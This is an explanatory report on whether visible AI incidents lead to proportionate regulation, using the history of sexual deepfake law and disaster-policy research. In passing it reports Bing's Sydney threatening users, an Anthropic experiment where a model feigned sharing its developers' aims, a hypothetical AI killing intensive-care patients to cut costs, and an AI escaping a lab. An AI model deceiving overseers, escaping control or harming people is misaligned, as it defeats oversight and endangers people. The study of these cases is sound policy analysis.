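# Do Visible AI Incidents Lead to Proportionate Regulation? The Warning-Shot Theory and the History of Deepfake Law

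## What is the warning-shot theory, and how can a historical record test it?

The warning-shot theory is the claim that visible AI incidents will lead governments to adopt adequate rules in time. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger and that people expect to prompt action against it. Many people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, hold some form of the theory. It affects what they do, because anyone who expects a frightening but survivable accident to make legislatures act has less reason to fight for unpopular rules beforehand. The theory is about how governments behave, so history can provide evidence for or against it. AI has already produced one fairly long record of public harm and response in the case of sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated images that show real people naked or in sexual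 acts. Journalists reported on them from late 2017, and the first US federal law against publishing them dates from May 2025.

### Fire alarms, warning shots and focusing events

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an early and influential essay from October 2017, argued that no clear signal would ever come. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work. Yudkowsky asked what a fire alarm does, starting from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room, and in five of the eight groups nobody reacted or reported it. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference.

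Yudkowsky argues that people in the smoky room fear looking foolish more than they doubt the fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but people walk out when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, which makes it socially safe to act. The essay predicts that signs of approaching AGI will always be open to dispute, so they will never make it socially safe to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the essay, quoted the remaining choice in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017): act without an alarm, or wait until acting does little good.

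A warning shot differs from a fire alarm, though writers often conflate them. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer for newcomers, uses an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as its typical example of a warning shot. Its typical fire alarm is an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided people had agreed beforehand that such a medal meant human-level reasoning was near. A fire alarm therefore depends on prior agreement about a milestone, whereas a warning shot is supposed to frighten people even without such agreement. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build AGI, discusses the hope that a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment", will bring about global cooperation. It calls this a common prediction and credits it to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, writing in 2019. Within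 a few years, the term had its own reference entry, *Warning shot*, on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The entry's edit history cites a 2020 post by Daniel Kokotajlo asking which warning-shot scenarios were most plausible.

The term "warning shot" has no settled meaning. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of AI, collects half a dozen overlapping terms and notes that people use them inconsistently. It borrows a demanding definition from the EA Forum, in which a warning shot is a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction) by raising concern about later catastrophes. In the same scheme, a "warning sign" is anything that raises such concern, even a persuasive book. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern holds in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*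 that, by definition, nothing bad happens in a warning shot. Most people who hope for a warning shot seem to have in mind something between a global catastrophe and a harmless event, with real victims and a limited toll.

These definitions have a bigger problem than severity. The EA Forum's definition counts an event as a warning shot only if it reduces risk, so a catastrophe that left everybody unmoved would not qualify. By that definition, warning shots always work, and no historical record could show otherwise. Gwern makes the same complaint more generally, calling a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Some people saw a machine displaying hostile intentions and others saw a minor bug, so they disagreed about whether a warning shot had occurred. Microsoft patched it, and Sydney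 soon became a running joke.

Political scientists met this difficulty earlier and have a workable answer. They use the term *focusing event* for a sudden, harmful, widely noticed event that puts a problem on the policy agenda. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and defined it loosely enough to include a powerful symbol or a politician's personal experience. Thomas Birkland made it stricter in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his stricter version. The event must be sudden and relatively rare, it must do harm or reveal the possibility of harm to a definable place or community, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland also uses the term *potential* focusing event, since nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will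 command. This makes a test possible, because an observer can classify an event by features visible on the day and only afterwards look at what governments did.

### The theory as a chain of claims

Put that way, the theory is several claims, each of which needs the one before it.

1. An incident involving AI occurs.
2. The public and policymakers notice it.
3. They blame AI for it, or the people who make and sell AI.
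4. They demand rules.
5. A legislature or regulator adopts a law.
6. The law is adequate to the danger and comes in time.

The theory's opening claim depends on what counts as an incident, and databases define the term differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares their definitions. The AI Incident Database includes any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated, while AIAAIC requires a sudden event "that becomes public". An analyst who counts only public events has already assumed that people notice incidents, and will overestimate the strength of the chain from incident to regulation.

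People can blame the wrong cause even when the harm is enormous. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital reports a power cut and another a faulty firmware update, lawyers offer whatever explanation protects their clients, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. Elmore invented the scenario to make a point, but nothing in it is far-fetched.

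Blaming AI for an incident also doesn't guarantee a demand for restraint. For this reason, *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 analysis that sets out eight criteria for a successful warning shot, lists "backlash" separately from "attribution". After an AI-assisted cyberattack on a power grid, the natural response may be to ask for more AI to defend the grid. Demand for regulation can also come long before a law. On 15 September 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The same day, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026) described an industry urgently warning of harm while the president and Congress were in no hurry to act.

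*Strategic Preemption* gives a reason to doubt that a bad enough scare would make companies careful without being forced by law. In its model, a developer compares the payoff of leading the race with the payoff of following, and a disaster harms leader and follower equally. The harm therefore cancels out of the comparison, and learning that it is larger than everyone thought leaves the pressure to deploy first about the same. In the model, an incident changes the race only if it is severe enough to make governments impose liability or otherwise alter the payoffs. This result depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything, which may be too strong. If the assumption is even roughly right, though, the warning-shot theory depends on the last two claims in the chain.

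### A weak version and a strong one

People who say they expect warning shots to help can mean either that incidents make action more likely (the weak version) or that incidents are enough to produce adequate action (the strong version). *Preparing for a warning shot* takes the weak version, suggesting that pauses, deployment restrictions and mandatory oversight, which look politically infeasible now, may become discussable only after a concrete incident. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes a past belief in the strong version, that a warning shot would come, politicians would wake up, and legislation would cut the risks before it was too late. Elmore, replying to a reader who suspected that the strong version was a caricature, reported never having heard any account other than that AI causes a small disaster and then the political will appears.

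Let *I* stand for a visible incident and *A* for an adequate law in time. The weak version is that P(*A* | *I*) is greater than P(*A* | not *I*). The strong version is that P(*A* | *I*) is close to 1. The strong version claims far more, and optimism about each step isn't enough to justify it, because the five claims that remain after an incident must all hold. If each holds with a probability of 90%, given those before it, the whole chain holds about 59% of the time. At 80% each, it holds about a third of the time.

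Critics have mostly attacked the strong version. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Nate Soares (2022) treated COVID-19 as a warning shot for engineered pandemics and argued that the world's response fell far short of what the danger required. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Soares's book with Yudkowsky, adds that gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or more contagious in the laboratory, continued largely unhindered. These arguments don't refute the weak version, because the pandemic might still have raised the odds of a ban on such research from very low to low.

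### What would count as a proportionate response?

The word "adequate" needs content too, or a defender of the theory can call any statute a success. A proportionate response is one that does well on four measures:

- **Speed:** how long the law took, counted from a stated starting point, and how much harm people suffered meanwhile.
- **Coverage:** how much of the harm the law reaches, including the people and companies that make it possible.
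- **Enforcement:** whether anybody applies the law, and whether victims obtain anything from it.
- **Restraint:** whether the law leaves lawful conduct alone.

Passing a law does not by itself satisfy any of these conditions. DeLeo and colleagues warn that legislation after a disaster is not evidence that policymakers learned anything, since many such laws only give existing programmes more money.

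Regulation can be disproportionate by being too weak or too strict. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) illustrates too little regulation with radio before 1912, when no authority allocated frequencies and amateur, maritime and transoceanic signals interfered with one another. According to the paper, this disorder contributed to the loss of the *Titanic*. As an example of too much regulation, it cites an AI start-up that reported spending over 40% of its budget on compliance, compared with a software industry norm of 15%. This is one firm's account of its own costs, so it illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how common it is.

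Public alarm can also lead to action against the wrong target. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events that hardened European opinion against genetically modified crops and helped bring about a de facto moratorium, although it rates the disease's relevance to those crops as low. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book cites the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 11. Both were vigorous responses to a shock, so both would support a theory that predicted only "action". A response can also do well on one measure and badly on another. A legislature in a hurry may write broad language, which improves speed and perhaps coverage but weakens restraint. The same statute may also do both too much and too little, threatening lawful satire while leaving the makers of the abusive software alone.

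### Why sexual deepfakes are a candidate test

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person. Sexual deepfakes are one kind of nonconsensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or nude images of a real person, authentic or fabricated, made or shared without their consent. Making a sexual deepfake no longer takes skill, because nudification tools turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. These tools may be apps, websites or features of general AI models.

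Deepfakes are an unusually good test of the theory because the early claims in the chain are hardly in doubt. The images circulate where reporters and legislators can find out about them. Deepfakes are by definition made with AI, so there is none of the confusion about its role that arose in Elmore's hospitals. The victims are particular people who can describe what happened to them, and some are famous. Hardly anyone defends the practice in public; the usual objections to legislation concern its breadth and its effect on lawful speech. The open question is whether lawmakers act, and how well. If the strong version of the theory fails under these conditions, it is hard to see why it should hold for an engineered pandemic, where AI's role might leave no trace.

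Deepfakes are a harder case than others, however, because anonymous users spread them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) contrasts them with self-driving cars, which a few identifiable firms operate. Uber suspended its road tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, whereas the industry showed no comparable restraint when new image generators were released. The statistical evidence for the contrast is weak. The paper compared reported risk in the six months before and after 17 events in the self-driving field, and the change after the Tesla Autopilot death of May 2016, for example, was far from statistically significant. The paper attributes this pattern to shock and quick response cancelling out within one window, but too few incidents would also produce it. Still, the point about who controls the technology is sound, and a poor score on enforcement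 might reflect the difficulty of catching anonymous users more than legislators' indifference.

### What the record would look like

If the strong version is true, a law should follow soon after the abuse becomes visible. It should cover the main forms of the harm and little else, and authorities should use it. Years of well-publicised abuse without a statute would count against the strong version, and so would a prompt statute that missed most of the harm. The length of the delay depends on the starting point. The federal law came about seven and a half years after the first reports, and sixteen months after fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the platform X in January 2024. A defender of the theory may say that the early reports were never a warning shot and that the delay should be measured from the Swift incident. That is fair if the defender can distinguish the two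 using criteria like Birkland's, without appealing to the fact that Congress acted after one and not the other.

The weak version predicts that lawmaking speeds up after the incident. There should be more bills, sponsors and votes than the earlier trend would suggest, and the people who moved the law should have done something they would not otherwise have done. This version is less plausible if the bill was already on its way, if another cause explains its passage, or if governments with no celebrity case acted just as early. A politician's mention of Swift in a speech is little evidence either way, because a sponsor will cite a famous victim whether or not the fame made any difference. Researchers can sort this out with process tracing, which tests a causal claim about one case by checking the record for steps that the claim predicts and rival explanations do not.

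### What a single case can and cannot establish

If visible, attributable, widely condemned harm went without an adequate law for years in even one case, then such harm does not always bring one in time. Few people explicitly claim "always", but a failure can also be strong evidence against the softer claim that incidents nearly always suffice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strong version gives an adequate and timely law a 95% chance after an incident, and that a sceptic gives it 30%. A failure then has a 5% chance on the first view and a 70% chance on the second, so observing one shifts the odds against the strong version by a factor of 14. The same failure is very weak evidence against the weak version. Suppose that version holds that an incident raises the chance of an adequate law from 10% to 30%. A failure has a 70% chance if that is right and a 90% chance if incidents do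 nothing, so the odds shift by a factor of only about 1.3. A single case can provide substantial evidence about the weak version only through the sequence of events within it.

Those figures also assume that whoever chose the case did not know how it ended. Deepfake law attracts attention as a test partly because the federal statute came so late, and a case picked for its lateness will be late whichever version of the theory is true. The delay still disproves the "always" version, but it cannot show how often governments are slow. Selection can also bias the record in the other direction. AI Impacts set out to list key events that activists had used to win support for policies, so it is unsurprising that most of the events on its list preceded some change in policy.

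Estimating a rate requires many cases selected by the same rule. DeLeo and colleagues treated COVID-19 as one of several outbreaks between 1995 and 2020 so that the peculiarities of a single pandemic would not determine the result. On the separate question of whether a computer champion at the board game Go signals that AGI is coming, Yudkowsky remarked that a thousand Earths undergoing similar events might provide the statistics. For AI law, the closest substitute is a handful of other countries and incidents. These cases are less independent than they appear, because legislatures read one another's statutes, and a country that acts without a scandal of its own may be reacting to a neighbour's.

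## When do shocking events change policy?

Political scientists have studied this question for half a century, mostly through American disasters. They find that shocks are much better at drawing attention to a problem than at producing a law. A law also needs a proposal, advocates and a willing legislature, which a disaster does not supply. Writers on AI safety have since proposed their own conditions for a shock to change policy, which partly match and partly contradict the older research.

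### Three streams and a window

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes policymaking as three mostly independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions competing for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists often draft long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream contains elections, the balance between parties, pressure from interest groups, and the national mood as politicians perceive it. When the streams join, a policy window opens, a short period in which a law can pass.

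A focusing event acts mainly on the problem stream. DeLeo and colleagues describe two other ways officials learn of problems: indicators, which are statistics that track a condition, and feedback from existing programmes. Kingdon thought problems often needed "a little push" beyond these, and a crisis can provide it. At its strongest, a disaster can "bowl over everything standing in the way of prominence on the agenda", though much more is needed to pass a statute.

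Policy windows also open without disasters. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) separates windows opened by a crisis or accident from those that policy entrepreneurs open from within. Kingdon defined these entrepreneurs as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues make the stronger claim that the streams could not join without them. If that is right, a law passed after an incident may depend as much on someone having a draft ready as on the incident itself.

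The framework's flexibility is a problem for any test of the warning-shot theory. Cairney (2017) observes in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that its concepts can fit most situations and that most scholars apply them superficially. Once a law has passed, an analyst can always find a recognised problem, an available proposal and favourable politics, since the law could hardly have passed without them. The framework only predicts something if the analyst judges the state of each stream before knowing the outcome.

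### Sudden change and fading attention

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started with a different question: why does policy in a field barely move for years and then change all at once? They call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. Birkland (2005) summarizes the mechanism in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, a lecture at MIT. Greater attention to an issue usually means more negative attention, which changes the "policy image", or how people generally understand the existing policy. The policy then becomes hard to defend. A focusing event can start this process, but so can a court ruling.

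On this account, the size of the response depends not only on the size of the event but also on how poor the policy's image already was and how well the policy is defended. A modest incident can therefore change policy more than a terrible one. The account also implies that years of inaction followed by a rush of lawmaking are ordinary, so the rush alone is weak evidence that the latest incident was special.

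Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public attention in America "rarely remains sharply focused upon any one domestic issue for very long", even when the problem continues. He divided the rise and fall of attention into five stages. In the first, experts and advocates know of the problem but the public has not noticed it. In the second, a crisis brings alarm and enthusiasm for solving it. In the third, people gradually realise what a solution would cost, and in the fourth, their interest declines. In the fifth, the issue passes into what Downs, as quoted by Cahn, called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

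*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (*Journal of Politics*, 1985) reports that organisational activity on an issue peaks either when public concern is highest or just afterwards. A government that has done nothing by the time the public loses interest has therefore probably missed the period of greatest activity. The timing does not show that public concern causes the activity, because active organisations can also increase public concern.

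Birkland disagrees that shocks are futile in the long run, as Downs's cycle can make them seem. Attention may fade, but a statute or agency created during the alarm can outlast it. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which DeLeo and colleagues credit with substantial changes to how the United States prevents and handles spills.

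### Why earthquakes produced laws and hurricanes did not

Birkland's comparison of disasters, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), is the best evidence on why similar shocks have different results. Birkland found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents in the study changed which issues dominated their field. The results then depended on the groups involved, some of which tried to expand the issue while others tried to contain it.

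After California's earthquakes, some people denied the danger while others worked to reduce it. Local boosters played down the risk after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, but scientists founded the Seismological Society of America the same year. Denial also followed the Santa Barbara earthquake of 1925. It was harder after the Long Beach earthquake of 1933, which did its damage on the edge of Los Angeles, and California passed the Field Act that year to make school buildings safer. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 led to laws on hospitals and on building near faults. In 1977 Congress created a national programme to reduce earthquake hazards. Birkland traces the programme to several events, including the Alaska earthquake of 1964.

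Hurricanes have no comparable list. Birkland could name only one, Andrew in 1992, that influenced state policy as much as the big earthquakes had. Congress did not create a programme for wind hazards until 2004, and modelled it on the earthquake one. The lecture offers several reasons:

- Earthquakes had a large professional community of seismologists and engineers who pressed for a national programme, while the community for hurricanes was small and had little presence before 2004.
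- Nobody can forecast an earthquake, so people dread it and want protection built in advance. Forecasters can warn of a hurricane, so people prepare and evacuate.
- Large earthquakes kept striking one state, which had the capacity to apply the lessons. Hurricane damage was scattered.
- Engineers can make a building safer in an earthquake, but protection from hurricanes relies on restricting where people may build, which is generally unpopular.

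Testimony to Congress fits this explanation. When no particular earthquake was under discussion, witnesses at earthquake hearings talked mainly about the national programme for reducing the hazard, but witnesses at hurricane hearings talked mainly about disaster relief whether or not a storm had just struck.

Earthquakes and hurricanes differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference affected policy. Florida's response to Hurricane Andrew suggests that severe damage can partly make up for a weak lobby of experts. The storm exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of building codes, and Florida tightened its codes and set up a catastrophe fund, even though it had nothing like California's community of engineers. Still, the earthquake record is evidence against the idea that a shock is enough to change policy, because engineers and seismologists spent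 decades preparing proposals and used each new earthquake to get some of them adopted.

Expertise helps less where people disagree about what the problem is. DeLeo and colleagues point out that school shootings regularly dominate the agenda but seldom change policy, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the cause and the solution. People also dispute who is to blame for industrial accidents. Birkland lists three competing explanations for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill: an act of God, a drunken captain, and government interference.

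### What AI safety writers add

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) sets out eight criteria. The event must be likely to occur and timely, meaning early enough that prevention is still possible. It must be visceral, so that people feel it, and sudden, so that they do not gradually get used to the danger. It must be unexpected, because an event that observers had fully predicted gives them no reason to revise their beliefs. People must attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was responsible, and must respond with hostility to further AI development (backlash). A policy response must also be available and have well-placed advocates.

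Most of the criteria concern whether a warning shot will change policy, but the likelihood criterion concerns whether one will happen at all. The analysis grades possible incidents on every criterion except the availability of a response, because that depends little on the kind of event. This is reasonable for comparing scenarios, but it leaves out the condition best supported by the earthquake record.

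Two cyberattacks illustrate the visceral criterion. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 criminals held the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, to ransom. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved. The analysis takes this to show that disruption of daily life matters more than technical sophistication. It may also show that Americans pay more attention to disruption at home than abroad.

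Holly Elmore, who founded the advocacy group PauseAI US, argues that a warning shot's effect depends on what its audience already believes. In Elmore's model, a warning shot works when it gives people information they already know would confirm that AI is dangerous, when they can recognise that information quickly, and when it points to an appropriate next action. Elmore's main example is seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation after studying the arguments about whether machines could ever master language. Elmore concluded that AI beyond human level would arrive within a lifetime, and within months had left a job in another field and started PauseAI US. Most people who saw ChatGPT converse did not react this way, and Elmore attributes the difference to prior beliefs.

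Elmore also describes warning shots that failed even among people who should have been ready for them. Before ChatGPT, according to Elmore, everyone in AI safety agreed that catching a model pretending to share its developers' aims would be a reason to shut everything down. When an experiment at Anthropic produced such behaviour, experts argued over whether it was really what they had meant, and the chance to act passed. The claim of earlier unanimity sounds too strong, but the example shows that people who agree on a warning sign in advance can still disagree about whether it has appeared.

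The episode fits Gwern's complaint that people have to conclude that an event was a warning shot, and Gwern gives a reason to expect them to reach the wrong conclusion. An AI too weak to do harm will look clumsy when it tries, much as a small child's threat to kill someone is funny. People can therefore take a near miss as evidence that the danger was close, or that the worriers were wrong because nothing happened. Those who profit from carrying on will prefer the second reading. Safety engineers call the result normalisation of deviance. Staff see repeated small failures without consequences, come to treat them as normal, and recognise them as warnings only in the report on the eventual accident. This argument applies less well to incidents that leave victims than to harmless ones.

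### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19

A comparison of four historical cases, written with AI in mind, identifies five conditions that help alarming events lead to international agreements: institutions that already have expertise and standing, clear attribution, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests, and solutions that are ready to use.

On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and its cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier. American regulators reformed operator training and emergency planning, and the nuclear industry set up its own body to inspect plants. No treaty followed, because the harm stayed within the United States and the country could correct the failures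 alone.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and its fallout crossed much of Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, before the Soviet government had admitted to an accident. Within five months, governments had negotiated two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them respond to one. They could act this quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had engineers and treaty lawyers on its staff, both sides in the Cold War trusted it, and the Soviet Union was already a member.

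In the ozone case, governments acted after a discovery, without a disaster. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, but the chemical industry held off regulation for about a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. By then the United Nations Environment Programme had a framework for negotiation, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. DuPont came to support controls, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They have since phased out 98% of the substances it covers, compared with 1990 levels.

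During COVID-19, governments also had an established institution, the World Health Organization, but they disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. Their 2025 pandemic agreement took more than three years to negotiate. It has no direct enforcement powers, and the United States is not part of it.

The comparison uses these four cases because they are well documented, discrete and often cited in debates about AI, and because the amount of cooperation that followed them varied. This variation helps because a study of successes alone could not distinguish the causes of agreement from conditions that are simply common. But a set of famous events omits forgotten shocks, so it cannot show how often shocks produce agreements. Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of five conditions, which could combine in 32 ways. The conditions come from the same cases that illustrate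 them, and the comparison does not test them on new ones.

Two examples the paper mentions in passing complicate its account. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and the same agency existed at the time, but it produced only a non-binding action plan. Governments agreed the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties without a major disaster. A shock therefore seems neither sufficient nor necessary for a binding agreement. The condition of "aligned political interests" also comes close to restating the result, because governments that sign an agreement have by definition found some interest in signing. The condition about borders has little bearing on whether a single legislature passes a domestic law.

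### Does COVID-19 show that warning shots fail?

Soares based the best-known case against warning shots on the COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2021, Soares was advising people in effective altruism to do all they could to make governments sensible about biological risk, as practice for AI. The test was whether countries would ban gain-of-function research. Soares considered this easier than regulating AI because the research had only a few enthusiasts and often depended on public money, whereas enormous commercial interests favour rushing ahead with AI and the argument for danger is more abstract. Soares argued that if governments could not manage a ban after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions, they would not manage AI. Soares judged that advocates had achieved "approximately nothing" by October 2022.

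The COVID-19 pandemic got Congress's attention. DeLeo and colleagues modelled 103 quarters of data on disease outbreaks and found that each rise of about 1.7 million COVID-19 cases went with some 70% more entries on emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record*. (If their model has the usual logarithmic form, the coefficient implies roughly a doubling.) Congress passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020, the first of them two days after it was introduced. Those laws paid for treatment, testing and economic relief, but none was designed to prevent another pandemic. The study covers only the first months of the crisis, and DeLeo and colleagues expected deeper reform later. Soares could fairly reply that it had not come after two more years. A reader of the essay gave the example of a $30 billion proposal for pandemic preparedness that was included in President Biden's main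 spending plan and later dropped.

One could reply that COVID-19 was a poor example of a warning shot. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that it does not fit the classic definition of a focusing event, because it was not sudden, it struck everywhere, and officials knew about it before the public did. That makes the pandemic a weaker test of shocks in general. But it offers little reassurance about AI, since an AI danger might also build up gradually and become known to insiders first.

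A better reply is that a government can do well on a hard problem and badly on an easier one. If so, governments' failure over virus research is much weaker evidence that they would fail on AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Soares's essay, called this the only viable counterargument he had heard. Another commenter, Mau, gave the example of nuclear weapons, which have spread very slowly even though states have had far stronger reasons to acquire them than anyone has to do gain-of-function research. A third, LawrenceC, objected that both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and could coerce smaller states. Mau answered that a frightening AI incident might give the United States and China a similar shared interest.

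This reply rebuts the conclusion that governments will almost certainly fail, but it does not rescue the strong version of the warning-shot theory. Kokotajlo himself tentatively put the remaining hope at 10%. The verdict on virus research may also have come too early. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes President Trump preparing to crack down on the field, after years in which scientists had largely kept the debate to themselves. If the pandemic contributed to this, it did so slowly and with help from a change of president, as one would expect from Kingdon's politics stream.

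### The conditions together

The accounts overlap enough to merge into one list of conditions under which a shock is likely to change policy.

1. *People notice the event quickly and feel its importance.* All the accounts agree on some form of this. The measured harm can be small, as at Three Mile Island.
2. *They can trace it to a cause.* Elmore, the eight criteria and the four-case comparison all require this, and Birkland's competing stories about the *Exxon Valdez* show how interested parties resist it.
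3. *A workable remedy already exists.* This has the broadest support, from Kingdon, the earthquake laws, the ozone treaty and the eight criteria.
4. *Organised people are ready to push the remedy.* Kingdon looks to entrepreneurs, Birkland to professional communities, Elmore to a public movement, and the four-case comparison to international institutions.
5. *Opponents are weak, divided or willing to settle.* The accounts conflict over how this comes about. The eight criteria call for hostility towards the technology, but controls on CFCs advanced when a leading manufacturer found that it could profit from them.
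6. *Action comes before attention fades.* Downs gives the reason. Birkland adds that a law passed in time can last after the public has moved on.
7. *The event is a surprise.* The eight criteria require surprise, while Elmore wants people who already know what such an event would mean.

The disagreement over surprise is partly about what the word means, because people can be surprised by an event and still know how to interpret it. Elmore did not expect ChatGPT but knew at once what to conclude from it, and California's engineers could not predict the date of an earthquake but knew which buildings would fall. So a shocking event may help change policy when the public is surprised and specialists are prepared. But DeLeo and colleagues note that when an event seems unforeseeable, the people responsible can blame chance.

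The accounts disagree more seriously about repeated incidents. Gwern and the 2026 analysis expect them to dull the public's reaction. DeLeo and colleagues cite disaster research which finds that opportunities for policy change tend to come from accumulated experience, including that of neighbouring places, rather than from single events. California's record supports the second view, but its earthquakes came years apart and each did visible damage. Smaller and more frequent harms may work differently, which matters for scoring deepfakes or any other AI incidents that people encounter constantly.

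## What was known about deepfake abuse before 2024, and why did Congress not act?

By the end of 2023, journalists and researchers had been documenting sexual deepfakes for six years, and members of Congress had heard testimony about the victims more than four years earlier. Congress passed several laws about deepfakes in that time, but none made it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake of an adult. The early steps in the warning-shot theory happened as predicted, but the process failed somewhere between the demand for rules and their adoption.

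### From a Reddit forum to high schools

*The State of Deepfakes* (2019), by Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, reports that on 2 November 2017 a Reddit user named "deepfakes" opened a forum for pasting famous women's faces into pornographic videos. Samantha Cole, a reporter for VICE's technology site Motherboard, tracked the user down and published the first in-depth article on 11 December. By mid-January 2018, members of related forums had built FakeApp, which let people who could not program run the face-swapping algorithm.

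*Exploring Legal Approaches to Regulating Nonconsensual Deepfake Pornography* (Williams, 2023) names Gal Gadot, Scarlett Johansson and Taylor Swift among the early targets of sexual deepfakes. Fakes of Swift therefore existed years before the images that spread on X in January 2024, and they did not lead to a federal law. Johansson told the *Washington Post* at the end of 2018 that going to court would be "a useless pursuit", which Rosen, in *Deepfakes and Intimate Partner Violence*, cites as a sign that even powerful people had lost faith in legal remedies. So a celebrity victim was not enough by itself to make Congress act. A defender of the warning-shot theory can reply that these fakes did not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because they accumulated on specialist forums and never reached the public and policymakers all at once.

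Private individuals became targets within weeks. VICE reported that Reddit users had begun sharing fakes of their high-school girlfriends and other people with no public profile. In January 2018 Cole described a chat-room user who had used hundreds of social media photos to make a deepfake of a girl from the user's high school. A case similar to the school incidents that alarmed parents in 2023 had therefore been reported almost six years earlier.

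Reddit removed the forum on 7 February 2018, within two months of Cole's first article. The earliest dedicated deepfake pornography site that Ajder and colleagues found dates from the same month. Much of the forum's community moved to another new site, MrDeepFakes. Its videos had drawn more than 1.5 billion views by November 2023, according to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024).

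In April 2018, pseudonymous accounts spread a sexual deepfake of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who had investigated corruption in Hindu nationalist politics. Some posts gave her home address and phone number. Death and rape threats followed, and for weeks she could not write and could barely eat. The law professor Danielle Citron described the attack to the House Intelligence Committee on 13 June 2019. Citron's *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2019) also describes the case of Noelle Martin, an Australian whose photos strangers had turned into pornography. The police had told Martin that nothing could be done.

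Ten days after that hearing, an app called DeepNude let people with no technical skill turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds. It did not work on men. Cole reported on the app on 27 June, the resulting traffic overwhelmed its servers, and the site went offline within a day. The creators withdrew the app, saying that "the world is not ready for DeepNude", and sold it in July for $30,000. This episode comes fairly close to a focusing event because it was sudden, it threatened an obvious group of people, and everyone could read about it on the same day. The app's withdrawal may have made a law look unnecessary, but copies of the software were already circulating and the creators could not recall them.

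On 11 July 2019, less than three weeks after DeepNude's launch, a bot with the same function appeared on the messaging app Telegram, probably running an open-source copy. Users sent it a photograph from their phones and received a fake nude for free. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020), in *Automating Image Abuse*, found 104,852 of these images on two public channels by the end of July 2020, a few of them apparently of children. They reported their findings to Telegram and to VK, the Russian social network that carried advertisements for the bot. Neither had replied by publication.

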